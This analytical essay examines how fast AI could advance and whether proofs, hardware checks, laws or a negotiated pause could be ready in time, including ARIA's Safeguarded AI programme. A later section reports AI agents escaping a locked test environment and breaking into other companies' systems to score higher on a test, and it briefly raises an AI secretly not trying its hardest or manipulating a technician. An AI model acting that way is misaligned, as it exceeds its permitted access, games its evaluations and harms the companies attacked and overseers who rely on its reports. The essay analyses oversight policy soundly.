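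As of late 2026, forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a decade. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a November debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

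None of these is a forecast of when a fast takeoff will begin. OpenAI's date is a company goal, and Erdil was forecasting full automation, which could come well after AI had become dangerous. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. A government that accepted this estimate and planned only for 2040 would run about a one-in-five risk of being more than ten years late.

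Still, the dates make useful deadlines for a short, a middle and a long case:

| Ready in time? | March 2028 | Start of 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about a few critical programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domestic law | Only at SB 53's pace | Yes, unless it takes as long as the EU's | Yes |
| Devices added to existing chips | Only on the fastest estimate | Yes, if work starts now | Yes |
| New secure chips in most data centres | No | Perhaps | Yes |
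| Treaty with technical checks | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Proofs about AI agents | No | Only on the fastest estimate | Probably |

**The short case** leaves 15 months. Added devices could be ready in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if governments acted immediately and as forcefully as Scher and Thiergart assume. A government could act sooner by refusing to buy AI services from any company that lacks proofs about the software protecting its models. Scher and Thiergart think a register of AI chips, a whistleblower programme and interviews with staff would each take less than a year. None of these would stop an unproved program from running.

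**The middle case** leaves about three years. If the hardware work begins now, the added devices would be ready between December 2027 and December 2029, just in time even on the slow estimate. If engineers wait a year for a law to pass, the devices would miss the deadline on the slow estimate. New secure chips might be ready a year early or two years late.

**The long case** leaves time for ordinary procedure, though less than one might expect. If a standard took eight years and the new chips then took five, the chips would be in place in December 2039. Working on both at the same time would leave years to run a first version of the rule and to find and fix its gaps. Proofs about AI agents could still be late, since if they took 15 years they would arrive at the end of 2041.

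### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build this technology has already had to change its plans because AI advanced so quickly. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research, launched the programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Its first director was David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

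The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would then build "gatekeepers" that let AI help run systems such as energy networks and clinical trials with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

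ARIA invited bids for the £18 million, due by 1 October 2025, but never awarded the grant. Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and the abilities ARIA had planned to fund now seemed likely to "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools instead.

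In 2026, ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. One reason was that dangerous AI was becoming openly available, which ARIA had hoped might not happen. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can get the same AI without one. Another reason was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. Ammann, who by then had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wants the programme to make society more resilient to AI instead.

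Neither change followed a technical failure. ARIA cancelled the AI work because it seemed unnecessary. It cancelled the second round before anyone could test a full gatekeeper on a power grid, so it is still unknown whether one would work there.

Results so far are modest. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with companies on products. The theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. By September 2026, some of those projects had closed and others were continuing, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

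ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), such projects should run in eight-week rounds. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure, then a separate "red team" attacks it for a week. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attacks test the proofs' assumptions, such as the specification. Projects in the first batch were due to start in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, which allows about eight rounds.

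The programme's change of direction is evidence about timing, because its leaders had more reason than most to believe in gatekeepers and still decided that securing software was a better use of the time left.

### Does the method need the AI it is supposed to control?

Tegmark and Omohundro want to deploy verified code in place of neural networks, so somebody has to turn what a network knows into code. One way is to ask the AI to write it down, as a physicist writes down how objects fall. But they concede that humans are the only species that can do this fairly well. An AI may need at least human-level general intelligence before it can write down everything it knows. The method would then work only after somebody had built the kind of system it was meant to make safe, which some researchers think would be too late.

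Tegmark and Omohundro offer a second way, in which another AI examines the network from outside using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers can measure every artificial neuron and connection, which brain scientists can't do with a living brain. This approach avoids the problem only if understanding a network takes less intelligence than the network has. They don't show that it does, and they expect the big advances to come once powerful AI systems do the work, which partly brings the problem back.

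A more promising reply is that the ability to write proofs has arrived before general intelligence. ARIA's cancelled grant and the proofs of 2026 support this. Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving it correct. In 2023 they called the last two "the two really hard steps". AI can now do both for many modest programs, though it can't do everything an expert can.

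So the circularity is no longer a serious objection to proofs about ordinary software, but it still is for skills that nobody knows how to write as a program, such as translating a novel. Better provers don't help with those skills, because there is no code yet to prove anything about.

In cybersecurity, AI's ability to write proofs arrived together with its ability to do harm, whereas the reply also assumes that the proofs came first. According to ARIA's call for proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them severe. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Defenders therefore don't have time to prove their software secure before attackers get similar tools.

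Even if proving did arrive first, it would have to arrive early enough to be put to use. A one-year lead would be enough to prove many programs correct, but probably not to install new chips.

The AI that writes the proofs might be untrustworthy. A checker would reject its false proofs, but wouldn't show whether an AI that failed to find a proof had really tried. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

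### A narrow mandate for a few critical systems

The quickest way to get a proof requirement ready is to apply it to less software. A government could demand proofs only for the software that protects AI models, controls dangerous laboratory equipment or runs parts of the power grid.

Existing tools can do some of this work, and there are few enough owners for a regulator to deal with each of them. Good evidence also suggests that the results hold up under attack. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used formal methods to secure vehicle control systems, including those of a crewed helicopter. According to ARIA, the systems withstood intense attacks by expert testers. A narrow mandate would be useful even if no takeoff came, since ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws.

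Proving software secure does nothing to slow a takeoff, and it removes only some of the things that a hostile AI could attack. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone cause 30–40% of cyberattack losses. Most of the rest involve deceiving people or compromising a supplier. A proof about the software doesn't prevent either, so an AI could still persuade a technician to open a laboratory.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that control over AI chips, chip factories and their suppliers could limit how fast frontier AI advances. A mandate that relied on this control might slow a takeoff, but it would probably need new hardware, so it would no longer be quick to introduce.

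### A law that waits for a trigger

A legislature could pass a broader mandate now that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain level of capability. The slow political work would be finished before the danger was obvious. Companies would know what was coming, and nobody would have to comply if AI progress stalled. This trigger is based on how dangerous AI has become, unlike the one O'Keefe and Frazier propose, which takes effect once compliance is cheap enough.

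Hardware takes years to install, so the trigger has to go off long before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete, without help, a project that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work. Suppose also that the length of project it can complete doubles every six months, and that the hardware takes two years to install. The length would double four times during installation, so the trigger must be set at 160 ÷ 16 = 10 hours. If the length doubles every three months instead, it would double eight times, and the trigger must be set at about 38 minutes.

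A ten-hour trigger might already have gone off. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. A trigger based on a broad range of projects might go off later than one based on this kind of task, and companies would argue about which to use.

A two-stage law would deal with some of this. The first stage would start immediately and pay for the specification and the hardware, and the second would require proofs once AI crossed the threshold. The government might spend the money and never need the result, but that is a small loss compared with having the law take effect when no chip can enforce it.

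The regulator would still have to notice that a company had crossed the threshold. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI that a company uses only in secret is harder to monitor than AI it has released, and in a fast takeoff the most important systems might never be released. The specification could also become outdated before the law took effect, as the first draft of the EU AI Act did before it passed, so somebody would have to revise the specification every year or so.

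### A negotiated pause

A pause in frontier AI development would delay the takeoff, and it is the only one of these routes that would give factories more time to make chips and experts more time to look for flaws in a specification. New secure chips would take 2 to 5 years, so if a takeoff would otherwise begin in March 2028, the pause would have to last between 9 months and almost 4 years. If the takeoff would otherwise begin in 2030, the pause might need to last up to 2 years, or might not be necessary at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days between models, which would leave time for some more proofs but not for new chips.

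A pause also needs verification, and the technical methods for it aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around checks based on chips, network taps and sensors until research on them advances substantially. An early pause would therefore have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

A limit on the size of training runs would also become less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing when the limit was set. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well, and research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

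Reaching an agreement might take less time than the treaty record suggests. Baker and colleagues point out that rival powers cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September. The UN Security Council adopted binding rules against financing terrorism 17 days after those attacks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than ten months after the missile crisis. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they agreed partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Governments that want to agree a pause quickly should therefore work out its terms beforehand. Waiting for a crisis is especially dangerous with AI, because the first serious warning might come after a takeoff has begun.

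The parties would also have to decide when the pause ends. If it lasted until someone could prove a whole frontier model safe, it might never end. It would be more practical to end it once the proof-checking hardware is installed and has survived attacks by engineers from every party. The parties could measure progress towards that, and each would have a reason to help finish the work.

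## Whether racing companies and states would accept it

A pause, a treaty or a proof mandate works only if companies and states that are racing one another accept it. Proofs can make some kinds of cheating easier to detect, but they don't give anyone a reason to comply. In 2026 several AI companies accepted new checks, and the United States and China began to talk about AI risks, but none of them agreed to a proof mandate.

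### When cheating pays

Cankaya's rule for deterring cheats applies to companies as well as states. It compares what an actor would gain by breaking a rule (G) with the chance that someone catches it (q) and the penalty if that happens (F). If the actor cares only about the average outcome, it complies when

```
q × F ≥ G
```

Suppose the gain from cheating, G, is 10. If the probability of detection, q, is 0.5, the penalty has to be at least 20. If proofs raise q to 0.95, a penalty of about 10.5 is enough. Proofs can therefore nearly halve the penalty needed, but it would still be 10 even if detection were certain. A $1 billion fine won't deter a company that expects to gain $10 billion from cheating, however good the evidence against it.

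Proofs raise q only for declared work. Suppose a hidden data centre costs 4 to build and disguise, which leaves a gain of 6, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it:

| Way of cheating | Gain after costs | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work, without proofs | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Declared work, with proofs | 10 | 0.95 | About 10.5 |
| Hidden data centre | 6 | 0.3 | 20 |

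Deterring both kinds of cheating takes a penalty of 20 with or without proofs. In this example the proofs achieve nothing unless inspectors also get better at finding hidden chips, or hiding them becomes more expensive.

The formula assumes that a cheat keeps the gain after being detected. If a check stops a forbidden program before it runs, the cheat gains only when the check fails, and the condition becomes q × F ≥ (1 − q) × G. With a gain G of 10 and a detection probability q of 0.95, a penalty F of about 0.53 is enough. This is a strong argument for putting checks in hardware, but someone still has to make the owners install the hardware.

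If nobody can impose a penalty, the penalty F is 0 and better detection does not deter cheating. A government can fine or close a company, but no court can do that to a major power, so other states would have to impose the penalty, through trade sanctions or by ending their own restraint. Ending restraint deters a state from cheating only if that state values the others' restraint more than its own lead.

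People already disagree about who should impose the penalty. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under liability alone, a company pays only if someone gets hurt and wins in court. If skipping a check has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and the victims have a 50% chance of winning, the expected penalty is $2.5 billion. In a worse disaster, the damages could exceed everything the company owns. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and says that obeying AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits.

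### Four costs of accepting checks

A company or state also has to decide whether to accept the rule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating, but each does better individually by defecting. A company willing to slow down if its rivals do could use evidence that they are slowing down. It has to weigh that benefit against delay, lost capability, exposed secrets, and dependence on a rival.

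How far a delay sets a company back depends on what has to wait. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But research continued in the meantime, and Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if companies did this throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

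A proof about the software that guards a model's weights should delay a company little, since engineers can write it while researchers continue their work. A proof that had to be finished before each new model could help with research would cause a much longer delay. If the law required a proof about the whole model, the delay would have no foreseeable end, because nobody knows how to produce such a proof.

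Requiring proofs usually reduces what a company can do with AI. A company that had to replace a neural network with verified code would lose whatever the network could do and the code couldn't. But a proof can expand what a company can do when the alternative is a ban. For example, a regulator that would otherwise keep AI away from DNA synthesis machines might allow it to place orders if a provable contract checked each one.

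Proofs could help most with protecting secrets. The companies' current plans rely on evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic can accept this from an organisation it has chosen, but it would hardly give the same access to inspectors from China. A zero-knowledge proof would let those inspectors verify a claim about a model without seeing the model or the data. For now, such proofs are too slow for large training runs, and ordinary formal proofs can't replace them because whoever checks one normally needs to see the program.

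Safety proofs would make a state less dependent on its rival for software, because it can check a proof about a program the rival wrote, but more dependent for hardware, which it can't check in that way. China would have particular reason to distrust American devices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China is already subject to those controls and might see a compliance device as another one.

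The rule itself can also favour one side. A limit on training operations hurts whichever country needs more operations to train an equally capable model. A proof would show that both countries had obeyed the limit, but not that the limit was fair.

### Would the cost of proofs fall over time?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a reason for optimism about the "safety tax", its term for the cost of safety measures, which gives companies an incentive to skip them. A company has to repeat its tests for every new system, but Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that most of the cost of proofs might come once, in writing the specification and developing the tools, after which each new system would be much cheaper to verify. They limit this claim to "some approaches", and say it holds only once good specifications and scalable methods exist.

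Suppose the groundwork costs 100, each proof then costs 2, and testing a system costs 10. Proofs would become cheaper overall with the 13th system, when they would have cost 126 in total and tests 130. But if a fifth of the groundwork had to be redone for every system, each system would add 22 to the cost of proofs, and they would always cost more than tests. This is a real possibility for advanced AI, because a more capable system is better at finding gaps in a specification that was good enough for its predecessor.

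The no-crash proofs of October 2026 support part of the claim. One description of the processor and one kind of specification were used for 123 libraries, so the effort of writing them fell per library with each use. The proofs themselves still averaged about 750,000 lines for each entry point. They were practical mainly because AI had become good at writing proofs, and that is perhaps a more important reason than reuse for the work becoming easier.

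Sharing the groundwork gives each company a reason to wait for another to go first. The first company to write a good specification spends 100, and every competitor spends 2 once the specification is public. Governments can solve this by funding the groundwork themselves, as the UK is doing through ARIA.

Even free proofs would remove only part of the incentive to cheat. If 3 of the 10 units of gain come from saving the cost of the proof, the other 7 come from running a system that the rule forbids. With q at 0.95, making the proof free lowers the necessary penalty from about 10.5 to 7.4. Cheaper proofs do weaken the incentive to cheat, but the argument applies best to companies that would willingly obey the rule if showing compliance were cheap, and has little bearing on those that want to do what the rule prohibits.

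### What AI companies accepted in 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want these tools prepared but are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Proof checkers could be among the tools, and the letter is good evidence that many insiders would welcome some means of verification, although employees' signatures don't bind their employers.

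In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further. It proposes outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits on the pace of AI among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei describes such evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pacing. This shows that a leading company will accept intrusive checks by people, but those checks don't require a proof.

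Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Their support did not require them to give anything up at that stage. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leader most, so agreement from Anthropic's competitors is stronger evidence than agreement from Anthropic, but only once it requires them to give something up.

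Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". In the model's terms, the auditors might raise q, but F is little more than embarrassment.

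Amodei's plan of 30 November would back the checks with real penalties. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, but the company made this small sacrifice before its rivals did. Investors seem not to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a 90-day wait.

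The officials in this plan would judge risks from tests and assessments, not mathematical proofs. OpenAI's leaders also want companies to prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The leaders presumably mean "prove" in the everyday sense, since nobody could meet a mathematical standard of proof.

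Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by burdening competitors. The charge is weak against the waiting period, because that would mostly restrict the leading companies. It could be stronger against a proof mandate. If every company had to pay the groundwork cost of 100 itself, a company with 100 products would pay 1 per product, while a start-up with two would pay 50 per product. If the state published the specification and the tools, both would pay only for their own proofs. Supporters of a mandate who want to meet this objection should therefore ask for public specifications from the start.

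OpenAI gave up some time in July by pausing its model training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Axios reports. But it was reacting to a security breach, so the pause is weak evidence that the company would accept a check that could stop it beforehand. Basu describes a *New York Times* report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is evidence that it might not accept one.

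The companies' support may not have much influence in Washington. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports that officials there are losing patience with AI leaders and see them as a political liability. Lotz expects the balance of power in the capital to shift soon and notes growing calls for restrictions. A binding law is therefore more likely than it was in the summer, but nothing suggests that it would require proofs.

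### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026), the two countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet is also one government's account, and Beijing did not comment immediately, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), which describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs".

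Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is one official's account. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work, and the US was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

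An incident channel involves no verification, since each side decides what to report. The military understanding could in theory lead to something a proof might check, but it would be a poor place to start. A developer could prove that a weapon's software never fires without a signed order from an officer. That wouldn't show that the officer had thought about the order, or that the weapon runs the program covered by the proof. The two governments would also have to give each other access to some of their most secret software.

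Analysts disagree about how much the US and Chinese governments will do. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) also cautions in its headline against ruling out action by them. Lifland thinks a deal is necessary because making advanced AI safe would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

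Proofs address only part of this disagreement. They could reassure each government about the other's declared work, which would make a slowdown less risky. But if Amodei is right that the main danger is a rival who keeps going, governments most need evidence about the rival's hidden work, which proofs don't provide. Shih and colleagues want the two countries to develop verification methods through research that both trust. Each government would give up far less by doing this than by slowing down, so the proposal is a fairer test of whether they are interested in checks at all.

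### Actors outside the agreement

All six signatories of the White House accord are American companies. A deal between the United States and China would cover more of the frontier, but it would still leave out other countries and, above all, people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best of these models are some months behind the best closed ones. The users of open-weight models are too numerous and anonymous to negotiate with, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

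Actors who stay outside a deal matter even to those who join, because they limit how long restraint is worthwhile. Suppose the outsiders are six months behind and everyone is advancing at the same speed. If the members stop, the outsiders catch up in six months. If the members slow to half speed, it takes a year. After that, the members' restraint no longer keeps dangerous AI out of the world and only gives away their lead. Actors who foresee this might refuse to join.

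The outsiders might slow down too, however. Some developers improve their models by training them on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation, and they would have less to copy if the best models improved more slowly. Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", while insisting that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. If the crackdown worked, outsiders would fall further behind, and the members of a deal could move slowly for longer.

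q and F are both close to zero for people who run downloaded models at home, so requiring safety proofs for models would hardly affect them. Checks on actions, such as orders for DNA, are more useful because they reduce G even for people who have signed nothing. These checks don't help against harm that needs no special equipment, such as fraud or hacking badly protected computers.

### Would a warning event change the calculation?

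Many people who doubt that governments will act expect a serious accident to change governments' minds. One warning came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, the breach led to the pause in training and also prompted Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster progress, to say that companies might have to pace AI development.

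The best argument that a worse event would change the calculation starts from the large effect this one had, even though it hurt nobody and caused little damage. The open letter appeared a week later, and Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for the September proposal. A disaster that killed people would put far more pressure on governments to punish violations. It would also make racing look less profitable, since customers and investors would avoid the companies they blamed. Suppose G is 10, F is 4 and q is 0.5 before the event. The expected penalty, qF, is only 2, which is less than G, so cheating is worthwhile. If the event raises F to 30 and lowers G to 8, the expected penalty rises to 15 and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

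The best argument against this is that the same event could raise G. A government that sees AI agents break into a country's banks learns that AI is dangerous, but also that it is a powerful weapon a rival may soon have. If that raises G to 20, an expected penalty of 15 is no longer enough. Each side could also blame the other's carelessness and conclude that its own laboratories are safe. Amodei warns that it would be easy to dismiss the July breach as one company's failure. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and did not see the fears about AI as a reason for new rules.

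Proofs would matter most in a case like this one, where the penalty is large but not overwhelming. With F at 30 and G at 20, raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 lifts the expected penalty from 15 to 28.5. That is more than G, so an actor that would have cheated on its declared work complies instead. But the proofs would have to be ready when the event happened, because governments under pressure will use whatever tools they already have, which in 2026 were auditors, waiting periods and promises.

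The response so far fits the pessimistic case better. Four months after the July breach, the companies had a voluntary accord without penalties, and one of them had promised to wait 14 days. This is weak evidence about what would follow a real catastrophe, since governments have often accepted measures after a disaster that they had refused the year before. It is better evidence about near misses, which seem to prompt calls for checks that no one then imposes.
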